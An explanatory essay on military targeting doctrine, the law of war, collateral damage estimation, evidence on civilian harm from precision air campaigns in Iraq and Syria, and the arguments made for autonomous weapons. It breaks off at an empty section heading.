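# Military Doctrine on Autonomous Weapons and Human Judgement in Targeting

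## How armed forces choose targets, and the terms used here

Targeting is the process by which an armed force selects the people and objects it will attack, ranks them, and matches a weapon or some other means to each. A large staff of intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders works on each target in turn, sometimes over weeks and sometimes within minutes. Software now does part of that work, and some weapons can find and strike a target with no operator involved after launch. Armed forces defend both developments by arguing that precise and autonomous weapons achieve the same military result with less force, and by promising that people will still exercise judgement and answer for each attack. To test those claims, a reader needs to know what judgements people make and where in the process they make them.

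### Doctrine, law, policy and rules of engagement

Doctrine is officially endorsed guidance on how forces should fight, or, as the U.S. Air Force puts it in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the "fundamental principles by which military forces guide their actions". For U.S. operations involving more than one service, the main public text on targeting is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). Commanders are to follow it "except when, in the judgment of the commander, exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise". It is still the newest public edition, although Bloomberg News reported in June 2026 that the Pentagon had approved an unpublished revision in April.

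The law of war allows no such exception. It binds both states and individuals, and a commander who breaks it may face trial, whereas one who departs from doctrine may only have to explain the decision to a superior.

Policy is a decision by a government or ministry about what its own organisations must do, such as which weapons need senior approval before anyone builds them. It is binding within the ministry, which can change or waive it. Rules of engagement are directives from a military authority that set the circumstances and limits under which forces may start or continue fighting. They can be stricter than the law, for example by forbidding a pilot to attack a bridge that is a lawful target.

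Official papers on artificial intelligence (AI) also differ in force, so an assurance about human judgement carries more or less weight depending on the kind of document it appears in. In 2021 the Pentagon sent out six tenets for building AI responsibly. Alissa Czyz of the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, directed a review of military AI projects. She said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets are a memo, "not a department instruction". Four of the ten officials her office surveyed said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets.

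### Autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons and decision support

American policy classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, classes a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

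A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model. A missile that an operator sends against one column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while one programmed to search a valley and attack any tank of that model is autonomous. The two missiles could have identical components, because the classification depends on what the operator decided before launch.

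In a semi-autonomous weapon, software may detect, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. The category also includes "fire and forget" homing missiles, provided crews use tactics that make it likely that the missile's seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. The classification of these missiles therefore depends partly on how well crews carry out those tactics.

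A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets or actions but leaves the decision to attack to a person. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include what they call targeting automation in this category, and they advise commanders to automate the steps of targeting where possible while continuing to stress careful analysis. Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, applies only to weapon systems. It therefore does not cover a program that sends a ranked list of targets to an officer's screen, with no weapon attached, even if the list has more influence than any missile seeker on what the force attacks. The law of war still governs any attack made using the list.

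Two phrases from engineering are common in this debate. A weapon has a "human in the loop" if a person must start each attack, and a "human on the loop" if the system starts the attack while a person monitors it and can stop it. The directive uses neither phrase. Its nearest equivalent to a human on the loop is the "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, which lets an operator end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Such a weapon is still autonomous under the American definition because it can fire without any action by the operator.

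None of these terms has a settled definition. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) starts from the complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

### The legal rules on attack

The most widely used statement of the rules is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has signed but never ratified it, but American targeting doctrine restates most of the same rules, some as customary law that binds every state.

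Distinction, set out in Article 48, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 prohibits attacks on civilians, who lose that protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A school can become a military objective when soldiers occupy it and can stop being one when they leave.

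Proportionality limits attacks on lawful targets. Article 51 prohibits an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage he anticipates. The test concerns what he could expect beforehand, so the number of people actually killed does not by itself determine whether the attack complied with the rule.

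Precautions are the practical steps through which armed forces apply the other rules. Under article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances prevent it. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

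Some of these rules are flat prohibitions. Nobody may set out to kill civilians, whatever the military gain. Applying that rule still requires a judgement of fact, such as whether a man with a spade is digging a drain or laying a mine. Article 52 requires a judgement about a particular place at a particular time, and article 57 requires one about what was feasible there. Proportionality requires the most judgement, because the commander has to compare expected deaths with expected military advantage. The two share no unit of measurement, and the treaty sets no number at which harm becomes excessive.

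States also differ on what counts as a military objective. The United States includes objects that contribute to an enemy's capacity to fight or sustain a war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the treaty text does not mention the capacity to sustain a war.

### The six phases of the joint targeting cycle

The joint targeting cycle is the repeated sequence by which a force sets aims, develops and approves targets, strikes them and assesses the result. American doctrine divides it into six phases, some of which can run at the same time. This section illustrates the phases with an invented case, in which a coalition is at war with an opponent who fires ballistic missiles from trucks. Coalition analysts know that the opponent has about twenty of these launchers, but not where any of them are.

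Phase 1 covers the commander's objectives and guidance. The joint force commander, the officer in charge of all the services taking part, sets priorities, specifies what forces may do to which kinds of target, and decides who else may validate targets or approve lists. In the launcher case, the commander judges the missiles dangerous enough to designate the launchers "time-sensitive targets", for which he will divert aircraft and sensors from other tasks. Under the doctrine, only he can make that designation, because it means accepting a higher risk. He must weigh possible harm to civilians and his own forces against the danger of letting a launcher escape. He makes this judgement days or weeks before anyone sees a truck, and it affects every later judgement.

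Intelligence analysts do most of the work in Phase 2, target development. They study the enemy's missile force as a system of launchers, resupply vehicles, command links, weather radars, fuel stores and the roads that connect them. They assess how critical and how exposed each part is, and how quickly the enemy could replace it. They may decide that the fuel store matters more than any single truck, which is also a judgement. They open an electronic folder for each possible target and add to it until the entry meets a set standard.

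Two checks with similar names follow. The first, vetting, is optional. At the commander's request, intelligence agencies outside his staff check whether the target is what the analysts believe it is and does what they believe it does. The Joint Chiefs of Staff intend vetting for targets that have a high risk of misidentification or may have both civilian and military uses, and they warn that vetting every target would overload the agencies. The agencies' findings do not limit the commander's authority to strike. The detailed standards are in a separate 230-page manual, *Target Development Standards*, whose disclosure Motherboard reported.

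During validation, a board or similar body checks whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Lawyers, called staff judge advocates in the American services, review the selection and give advice, but they do not decide. Targets that pass go on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some limit applies, such as a ban on cluster munitions. The board works largely from the folder it receives, so if the analysts have mistaken a school for a barracks and nobody asked for vetting, even a careful board can approve the school as a target.

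The no-strike list is separate from all the target lists. It contains objects and entities that international law or the rules of engagement protect, such as hospitals, schools, religious and cultural sites, and the embassies of countries outside the war. A commander must ask for an object's removal from the list before he can lawfully authorise a strike on it. The list protects a building only if staff have entered it and kept the entry current, so the doctrine calls for continuous updating. Absence from the list does not make a building a lawful target, since an unlisted block of flats, for example, is still a civilian object.

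In phase 3, capabilities analysis, specialists work out which weapon, and how many, will produce the effect the commander wants. They call this weaponeering. The stated aim is to apply enough force to create that effect while keeping collateral damage and waste to a minimum, so the efficiency argument for precision is already part of the ordinary procedure. Trained staff also use a separate formal method to estimate the likely harm to civilians. Their estimate informs the decision but does not settle it, since the doctrine bars any decision "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process" where civilian lives are at stake. For the launchers, the weaponeers can prepare options in advance, but they cannot yet judge how a blast would affect the surroundings because they do not know what those are.

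In Phase 4, the commander decides on the prioritised list and forces are assigned. The commander can approve the list, reject it or approve it with changes. The draft list often has more targets than the available aircraft and missiles can reach, so planners draw a line across it where resources will probably run out. Units then receive their orders. Targets that raise serious concerns about collateral damage or diplomacy, which the doctrine calls "sensitive", go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

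In phase 5, the units plan in detail and then attack. Staff and crews must check that each target is where the folder places it and still contributes to the objectives. In phase 6, combat assessment, analysts estimate the damage to the target, the collateral damage and how well the munitions worked, and recommend whether to strike again. They report their findings to the commander for the next round of targeting.

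NATO's counterpart to the American text is *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), known as AJP-3.9, which the member nations approved and agreed to use. Its scope is wider in one respect, because American doctrine defines a target by the function it performs for the adversary, whereas NATO presents targeting as the use of all military capabilities towards a range of actors, "not only against an adversary". Authority for the actions NATO forces carry out also comes from a different source, the North Atlantic Council, where every member government has a seat. American officers in a multinational command should follow that command's doctrine where the United States has ratified it.

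### Targets that appear during operations

Planners can't schedule a strike on a launcher for the next day if they don't know where it will be. For such cases, the doctrine provides a faster sequence within phase 5, called dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same general standards apply as in slower planning, but staff may know less about the target before they strike. The doctrine allows them to treat it as fully developed once they have "sufficient" intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, which someone has to judge under time pressure.

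The Joint Chiefs of Staff include an example from Afghanistan. In September 2003 a task force in the Sami Ghar mountains spent some time tracking a target, and its teams broadcast radio messages telling civilians to avoid the area. On the night of 16 September intelligence sources detected the target outside a remote village. Imagery staff assessed the likely collateral damage, and the crew of an AC-130 gunship identified the target and received clearance to fire. The task force counted eight enemy dead. The account comes from officers writing in an American artillery journal and includes no independent check on who the dead were. It still shows how much of a fast strike people can prepare beforehand.

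In the launcher example, a drone's camera picks up a long vehicle under a tarpaulin at 05:40. The vehicle is forty metres from a four-storey block of flats and two streets from a clinic on the no-strike list.

In the find step, the analyst watching the video has what the doctrine calls an emerging target, a detection that deserves a closer look. She can put it forward for fast action, pass it to the slower planning process, keep looking, or discard it. She has to judge whether the shape looks enough like a launcher to pull other sensors away from their tasks. If she decides it does not, it might be that nobody else sees the image.

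**Fix.** Operators point other sensors at the vehicle. This step has to produce a precise location, an estimate of how long the target will stay, and positive identification. Positive identification usually requires reasonable certainty, before an attack, that the object or person is a lawful target. American doctrine lists the evidence that can support it, including visual recognition, electronic signals, and systems that tell friend from foe, but its definition gives no percentage for "certainty". So analysts must judge both what the vehicle is and how sure they need to be. A mobile crane, for example, is also long and travels under a cover. They estimate that the vehicle will drive off within half an hour. Even if they identified it perfectly, they would still not know who is asleep in the flats.

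**Track.** Sensor operators keep the vehicle in view until the engagement is over. If they lose it, they must normally fix it again. Suppose it passes behind a warehouse and a similar truck comes out on the far side. An operator has to judge whether it is the same one. If they wrongly decide that it is, they apply the earlier identification to a different vehicle.

Most of the legal questions arise in the **target** step, which the doctrine warns can take time. Operations staff validate the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the lists. Weaponeers offer options: use a large bomb now, use a smaller one that might leave the launcher repairable, or wait to strike until the launcher is further along the road. Other staff estimate the harm to people in the flats. The legal adviser says whether that harm could count as excessive and whether the launcher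 is a military objective, which it is by its nature if it has been identified correctly.

The officer with authority to engage then decides. He must weigh the residents against the people the missile might kill, and judge whether waiting is feasible. People in another city may die if he waits while the crew is raising the missile to fire, but if the truck is only parked, it may move onto an empty road within half an hour. No one on his staff can make this judgement for him, although the joint force commander will have told him in advance how much risk to accept. The doctrine allows the commander to accept more risk in a major campaign against weapons of mass destruction than in a limited operation.

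He may also lack the authority to decide. A target can be both time-sensitive and sensitive, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a ballistic missile site where the estimated collateral damage exceeds the limit in the rules of engagement. The launcher beside the flats could easily be such a case. The request would then go up towards Washington, using up some of the truck's half-hour. To save time on less difficult targets, commanders can delegate authority to whichever command post has the best information. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, all the steps from find to assess can happen on that aircraft, with far less coordination and a much shorter approval.

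**Engage.** An aircrew must receive and understand the order. Checks on the target's identity and the duty to cancel continue throughout the engagement, so the crew must still make its own judgement in the last minutes. For example, children may come out of the stairwell, or the wind may lift the tarpaulin and show scaffolding poles.

**Assess.** Analysts confirm whether the weapon hit and make a first estimate of the damage. After a confirmed miss, the commander may authorise another attack. The fuller assessment, including any count of civilian harm, comes in phase 6. For the launcher, assessment begins with an analyst who sees smoke from several kilometres up and has to judge whether the burning frame was ever a launcher and whether anyone was behind the broken windows.

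## The case that precision weapons reduce force

Precision-guided weapons are bombs, missiles and shells that steer towards an aim point after launch, for example by following a laser beam or satellite coordinates. The claim that they reduce force means that attackers use fewer munitions for each target and do less damage to whatever is nearby.

### Economy of force and military necessity

The argument draws on two principles. Under economy of force, a traditional principle of war, a commander uses as little combat power as possible on secondary tasks to keep more for the main one. Military necessity, a principle of the law of war, permits the force needed to defeat the enemy, provided no other rule forbids it. Together, they imply that force beyond what the objective requires is wasteful and hard to justify.

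The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intel Targeting Guide* describes targeting as recommending targets and the best weapons "to achieve a desired level of damage and effects". If one accurate bomb will bring down a bridge that used to take ten, military necessity no longer justifies dropping ten.

Economy of force, however, concerns the attacker's own resources and protects people living near the bridge only as a side effect. A commander who saves nine bombs may use them on nine other targets. The duty to limit civilian harm comes from the legal rule on precautions, and allies disagree about how far it extends.

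Under NATO's (2016) targeting doctrine, planners choosing between targets of similar military advantage should take the one with "the least risk of collateral damage". That wording closely follows Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. The United States entered a reservation to that paragraph of the doctrine, so the allies did not all adopt its strictest sentence on civilian harm.

The law of armed conflict also does not require guided weapons as such. The U.S. Air Force states in its targeting guidance that using unguided bombs against military objectives "is not of itself an indiscriminate attack". Dropping any munition, guided or unguided, on a residential area without regard to whether it contains a military objective is indiscriminate. The case for precision weapons is therefore mainly a claim about their results.

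### How accuracy changes the number of weapons

Circular error probable (CEP) is the radius around the aim point within which half the weapons land. If the misses scatter equally in all directions and follow a normal distribution, the chance that one weapon lands within a distance R of the aim point is

p = 1 − 2^(−(R/CEP)²)

When R equals the CEP, p is one half, as the definition requires. Suppose a planner wants a 90 per cent chance of at least one hit. The chance that all n weapons miss is (1 − p)^n, and he needs to bring it down to 0.1, which gives

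n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole weapon. If a weapon must land within 10 metres to destroy the target, the results are as follows.

| CEP | Chance that one weapon lands within 10 m | Weapons needed for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 0.7% | 333 |
| 50 m | 2.7% | 84 |
| 20 m | 15.9% | 14 |
| 10 m | 50% | 4 |
| 5 m | 93.8% | 1 |

The two formulas combine into n = 3.32 × (CEP/R)², so halving the CEP cuts the number of weapons needed to about a quarter. A smaller CEP also means that fewer weapons land far from the aim point. Of the 333 weapons with a CEP of 100 metres, about 166 land more than 100 metres away. With four weapons and a CEP of 10 metres, the chance that any lands more than 30 metres away is below 1 per cent.

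Accuracy also allows smaller warheads. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive's weight, so a weapon that lands half as far from its target needs about an eighth as much explosive.

These figures assume that the misses centre on the aim point, that each weapon's error is independent of the others, that every weapon works, and that one hit within 10 metres is enough. They also assume that the target is at the aim point. If analysts have placed it 30 metres from its true position, all four accurate weapons fall around the same wrong spot, and the chance that any of them lands within 10 metres of the target drops from 94 per cent to about 2 per cent.

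American planners allow for this by combining the weapon's delivery error with the error in locating the target. Each is expressed as the radius that covers 90 per cent of cases, and the total is the square root of the sum of their squares. A CEP of 10 metres corresponds to a 90 per cent radius of about 18 metres. With a location error of 30 metres, the total is 35 metres. Cutting the CEP to 1 metre would reduce the total only to 30 metres, because nearly all of the remaining error would come from the intelligence on the target's location.

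### How staff estimate collateral damage

Collateral damage estimation is the procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects before a strike and deciding who may approve the strike. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for all the American services and combatant commands, gives a detailed public account. Some details may have changed, since a newer edition dates from July 2024, according to the syllabus for the five-day course that qualifies analysts (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2026).

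Staff must answer five questions before any attack:

- Has someone positively identified the target?
- Are there civilians, protected objects or environmental hazards within the weapon's effects?
- Would another weapon or method reduce the harm and still accomplish the mission?
- If not, how many civilian casualties do they expect?
- Would the harm be excessive, and does the decision have to go to a higher commander?

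To answer the second and third questions, analysts use a "collateral effects radius", the distance within which a weapon poses more than a set level of risk to bystanders. The radius includes the weapon's total error. Analysts draw a circle of that radius around the target and look for anything civilian inside. If they find nothing, the estimate is "low" and the attack may proceed under that level's restrictions. Otherwise the estimate is "high" and they go on to the next of five levels. The launcher in the earlier example was parked 40 metres from a block of flats, so the estimate would be "high" for any weapon with a radius greater than 40 metres.

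**Level 1** uses a single radius that covers nearly every conventional weapon in the American inventory. Analysts also check that the target is valid, whether it has civilian uses, and whether striking it could release toxic material. A low result permits almost any conventional weapon. The launcher would get a high result, because a radius large enough for the biggest bombs would include the flats.

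Analysts do much of this work using imagery. If the imagery is more than 90 days old, they must tell the commander about the added risk. The earlier *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) set 90 days as the limit, but extended it to 180 if nothing suggested that the area had changed.

Level 2 covers only precision-guided weapons and uses the largest radius in that class. A low result restricts the attack to these weapons, which slightly raises the risk to the mission because the commander has fewer options.

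At **Level 3**, analysts and weaponeers look for a combination of warhead, fuze and delivery system that would still have the intended effect. This level has separate tables for unguided bombs and artillery. For the first three levels, the acceptable risk is a less than 10 per cent chance of seriously wounding an unprotected person standing on open, rolling ground in a summer uniform.

**Level 4** concerns nearby buildings. The weapon must explode inside the target structure or below ground, so that walls or soil absorb the fragments, and the expected blast damage to neighbouring structures must stay below 1 per cent. A truck's walls are too thin to absorb the fragments, so the weaponeers would have to set the weapon to explode below ground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that, at this level, nobody has characterised the effects of debris thrown by the blast, although operations have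 shown that it is a significant hazard to civilians.

Level 5 produces a casualty estimate using inputs such as population density tables and casualty factors for each class of weapon. Some targets, including any facility with both military and civilian uses, require this estimate whatever the earlier results. Analysts count everyone inside such a facility as a civilian unless they have more specific intelligence.

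The rules of engagement for each operation determine who may approve a strike, and particularly sensitive targets go through a separate review. Commanders also used to need higher approval if expected civilian casualties exceeded a set number, called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, but doctrine no longer includes it. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told Defense Daily that without such a number there is no "forcing mechanism" for discussing what harm is acceptable. The Pentagon says that its estimates are rigorous and that it routinely updates the method.

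When time is short, an aircrew or a controller on the ground may make a "field" estimate, usually by voice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a "degraded mode" that increases risk, and they want a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain.

Even a full estimate assumes that weapons function as designed. It excludes people whose presence staff cannot reasonably predict, such as pedestrians and passing drivers, and secondary explosions, such as those from ammunition stored in the target. PAX and Airwars' *Through the Rubble* (2020) examines the 2015 air attack on the industrial district of Hawija in Iraq, where explosives stored at the target devastated the surrounding area.

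The most important omission concerns the first question, target identification, on which every later step depends. Analysts confirm that someone has identified the target, but identification is not primarily their job. According to a footnote in the 2015 instruction, "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification", so the radii, thresholds and density tables address the smaller part of the problem.

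### The ground survey in northern Iraq

The American-led coalition used these methods on a large scale in its air war against Islamic State, the armed group that seized large parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014. A spokesman for U.S. Central Command called the air war "one of the most precise air campaigns in military history". By the coalition's own count, 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq had killed civilians, or about one in 157.

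Khan and Gopal (2017) checked that claim in *The Uncounted*. The two journalists chose a small town, a suburban municipality and a dense district of eastern Mosul, and visited the sites of all 103 air strikes carried out there while Islamic State was in control. They interviewed hundreds of witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, compared satellite images, and mapped the houses and facilities Islamic State had used. They then gave the coordinates to coalition analysts, who compared them with the strike log.

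Thirty of the sites lay within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike. Six of those strikes had killed civilians, at least 21 people in total. Extending the distance to 600 metres brought in 65 strikes, 15 of which had killed a total of at least 54 civilians. On either measure, about one in five strikes had killed civilians, 31 times the coalition's figure.

The multiple of 31 needs some caution. All the sites were in settlements, whereas the coalition's total covered the whole country, so the two rates cover different mixes of targets. The wider group may also include some Iraqi air force strikes. Six out of 30 is also a small number. If the sites were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 37 per cent, though even 10 per cent would be some 15 times the official rate. The survey also left out western Mosul, where the toll may have been the highest of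 the war, and all strikes after December 2016, when more ground commanders gained authority to call them in.

The coalition's log also had gaps. Coalition analysts thought it unlikely that the coalition had hit a water plant in Qaiyara, because the nearest logged strike was 600 metres away. Khan and Gopal found that the coalition had uploaded a video of a direct hit on the plant.

The causes of the deaths matter more for the precision argument than the exact rate. In about a third of the deadly strikes, civilians died near an apparent Islamic State target. Smaller and more accurate weapons can reduce this kind of harm. In about half, the journalists found no discernible target nearby. They may have missed some targets, since fighters move and evidence disappears. But better weapon guidance would not have saved people whom the coalition had mistaken for the enemy.

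In September 2015, a coalition strike hit two neighbouring houses in Mosul, and the coalition published the footage as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. The houses belonged to Basim Razzo and his brother, and the bombs killed Razzo's wife and daughter, his brother and his nephew. Both weapons landed where the crews had aimed them. A single bomb with a CEP of 100 metres would have had less than a 1% chance of landing within 10 metres of its aim point.

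Another strike followed an informant's report of a mortar under some trees near Qaiyara's rail yard. By the time the coalition acted, the fighters had moved the mortar. The bombs killed five members of a family who lived nearby.

Later reporting points to the same causes. Khan obtained 1,300 of the military's civilian casualty assessments and visited more sites. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project at Utrecht University, summarises her explanation as flawed intelligence, confirmation bias and misidentification. By then the military had counted 1,417 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, and The New York Times reported finding hundreds more that the military had not counted.

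### The battle for Raqqa

Between June and October 2017, coalition aircraft and artillery helped local ground forces take Raqqa, the Syrian city that served as Islamic State's capital. The Pentagon later commissioned RAND, an American research institute, to study the battle. Its researchers interviewed more than 80 people, including commanders, pilots and aid workers, and reviewed strike logs, after-action reports and casualty assessments, according to Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently's *Civilian Casualties*.

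The 2022 report gives estimates of 744 to 1,600 civilian deaths in Raqqa, according to AFP's *US could have done more to limit civilian toll in Raqqa battle* (2022). The coalition had acknowledged 178 deaths in 38 incidents, Baldor reported for the Associated Press, so the independent estimates were between four and nine times the official count. The fighting also left 60 to 80 per cent of the city uninhabitable.

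RAND found that the Pentagon had followed procedures stricter than the law of war requires, and it did not accuse the coalition of breaking that law. Military Times' *Pentagon policies don't do enough to prevent harm to civilians* (2022) lists conditions on the ground and a lack of good intelligence as the main explanations for the harm to civilians. Encircling the city and relying heavily on air strikes added to the risk. Most strikes came from dynamic targeting, and crews and staff had little local information about who was in the buildings.

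Amnesty International judged the coalition more harshly, accusing it of failing to distinguish between civilians and military targets and of ignoring the civilians present in every neighbourhood. Amnesty accepted that Islamic State used human shields, but argued that the coalition had known of the tactic long before the battle.

Raqqa also shows a limit of the estimation procedure. Staff assess one target at a time, so strikes that each have an acceptable estimate can together ruin a city. According to CNN (2022), RAND recommended that the Pentagon consider, well before anyone selects a weapon, how strategic choices affect the risk to civilians.

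### Where a weapon lands and who is there

The political theorist Maja Zehfuss argued in 2011 that a weapon can land where it was aimed without its operators knowing who is there. CEP measures only how close weapons land to the aim point. In Kabul in August 2021, a missile hit the car its operators had chosen and killed an aid worker and his family. PAX and Airwars similarly argue that precision is not a key determinant of civilian harm in cities. When reports of civilian deaths emerged from Mosul and Raqqa, officials repeatedly pointed to the accuracy of their weapons, as Airwars' *Death in the City* (2018) documents, but that accuracy could not show whether the people killed were fighters.

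In evidence to a British inquiry, Airwars (2018) argued that civilian deaths in urban fighting can almost never be seen from the air, because people die inside buildings. British forces aimed 32 per cent of their strikes in east Mosul at buildings, and 63 per cent in Raqqa. If surveillance misses a family both before and after a strike, the family appears in neither the estimate of expected casualties nor the official count of deaths.

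Some military officials dispute the numbers. Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, who had commanded the coalition, wrote that its critics could not match its detailed assessments and often relied on questionable sources. The coalition had footage and logs that outsiders lacked, but it did not routinely send investigators to the sites. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who ran the air campaign, told Khan and Gopal that establishing the truth would take both the view from the air and interviews on the ground.

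Officials also point out that Islamic State fighters hid among civilians, which no weapon can prevent. This explains the deaths near real targets better than it explains strikes on houses where there was no target. Their best argument is that an unguided attack on the same, correctly identified target would need more bombs and scatter them more widely. Neither the Iraq survey nor the Raqqa study contradicts that, but both undermine the inference that a campaign fought with accurate weapons must kill few civilians.

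Some officials add that the limits they used against insurgents are neither legally required nor practical in larger wars. *The Human Factor* (2022) argues that they overstate the difficulty, and cites Raqqa and Mosul as examples of what happens when commanders remove safeguards. A larger war would probably bring more strikes at short notice, leaving staff less time to find out who is inside a building before an attack.

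## The case that autonomous weapons reduce force further

Accurate bombs destroyed the wrong houses in Mosul because people had chosen the wrong aim points. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that machines could prevent some of these mistakes. A machine has no life to protect, so it could wait longer before firing, and it could keep checking a target until impact.

The main official version of the argument is the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the intergovernmental talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. It starts from economy of force and argues that more precise weapons serve both military and humanitarian aims. It lists five benefits: weapons could destroy or deactivate themselves, commanders could learn more about where civilians are, staff could better estimate the effects of a strike, weapons could identify and engage targets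 automatically, and troops would less often have to fire immediately in self-defence. The United States (2020) repeated the list in Geneva and added speed to the advantages of automatic engagement.

The second and third benefits come from software that advises staff, so they don't support letting a weapon select its own targets. Some of the other examples don't support it either. The Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs brought it down, but aircrew chose the bridge and pointed the laser at it. The AMRAAM air-to-air missile uses its own radar to find an aircraft that the pilot already intends to hit. The dispute is over a narrower case, which the United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) describes as using autonomous functions against specific targets that the operator "did not know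 of" when activating the weapon.

The Law of War Manual, which the Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* describes as authoritative legal guidance, takes a similar position. Under the manual, the law of war does not prohibit autonomy in weapons, and autonomy can help forces comply with it, as with homing munitions and self-destruct mechanisms. The people who use a weapon keep the legal duties, since an object cannot have duties.

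In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the roboticist Ronald Arkin is convinced that robots can behave more ethically than soldiers in battle, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, defend autonomous weapons on legal grounds against a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban. Their case combines several claims, each depending on different facts about the machine and where it is used.

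### Machines that need not protect themselves

A soldier at a checkpoint may have a few seconds to decide whether an approaching driver is a suicide bomber. If the driver is a bomber and the soldier waits, the soldier dies. Arkin argues that a robot could wait, because it doesn't need to protect itself and its commander can sacrifice it. Schmitt and Thurnher add that a machine could hold its fire until someone shot at it, which would remove much of the doubt about whether that person was a combatant.

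This works only if the machine is cheap enough to lose, its owners program it to wait, and no friendly troops are within reach of the threat. A robot escorting a patrol has people to protect, so its programmers would have much the same reason to make it fire early.

Most of the benefit comes from removing the soldier, which a remotely controlled robot also does. The United States cites remotely piloted aircraft and ground robots that scout ahead of patrols. Its closest example of an autonomous weapon is C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells and gives troops time to consider their response. C-RAM targets munitions in flight, so it does not need to distinguish fighters from civilians.

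Experience with remotely controlled weapons suggests that keeping operators out of danger is not enough to protect civilians. Arkin himself cites reports from 2010 that blamed a drone crew for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. In Ukraine, United Nations monitors reported that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in January 2025 than any other weapon, although pilots steer most of these drones by video from a distance. In May 2025, a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian units had deliberately attacked civilians with drones in and around Kherson, and a machine's lack of fear would not prevent such attacks.

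### Fear, anger and expectation

The second claim is that soldiers commit crimes and make mistakes because of emotions that machines lack. Arkin's main evidence is a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent reported mistreating non-combatants, which meant hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. About 17 per cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating non-combatants as those with low levels.

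The survey is good evidence that anger matters on patrol, though it relies on what troops chose to admit. It is much weaker evidence about air strikes, because analysts and crews in the campaign against Islamic State mostly worked far from the fighting, and the errors that killed Basim Razzo's family came from bad intelligence.

Expectation can mislead people even when they are not angry. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, believing it was descending to attack. As Schmitt and Thurnher point out, the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The official investigation found that the crew may have unconsciously distorted the data to fit what they expected. A machine would have read the altitude correctly, but it would still have fired if it had been programmed to treat every unidentified aircraft approaching the ship as hostile.

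Emotions also restrain people. Human Rights Watch argued that compassion is a check on killing civilians, and Schmitt and Thurnher replied that unchecked emotions had led to horrors in Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur. Both points are true. Arkin quotes a wartime study in which only 15 per cent of the American infantrymen interviewed had fired at the enemy, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians have since questioned those numbers, but if they are even roughly right, replacing soldiers with machines would remove a large source of hesitation. Fear could also still affect targeting, because an anxious commander can set a machine to fire on weaker evidence.

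### Stopping an attack

Self-destruct mechanisms are the best established of the claimed benefits, but they have the least to do with autonomy in choosing targets, since they need only a timer. Some anti-aircraft shells explode after a set time so that they do not fall on people below, and some mines deactivate themselves once they have served their purpose. These mechanisms prevent harm only if they work nearly every time and the weapon explodes or comes to rest somewhere harmless.

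The CBU-105 is an American bomb that scatters submunitions with sensors that search for tanks and other armoured vehicles. It is designed to avoid leaving unexploded submunitions behind, but researchers found some in Yemen after the Saudi-led coalition used CBU-105s there in 2015.

Aborting an attack because the situation has changed is much harder. Either a person must still be able to reach the weapon, or its sensors must detect the change and its software must respond correctly. Schmitt and Thurnher warn that the risk of results the commander did not anticipate grows with the time since a human last programmed the weapon. If planners studied people's daily movements in an area on Monday, a weapon that arrives on Thursday may be relying on outdated information about who is there.

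### Recognising a target at the last moment

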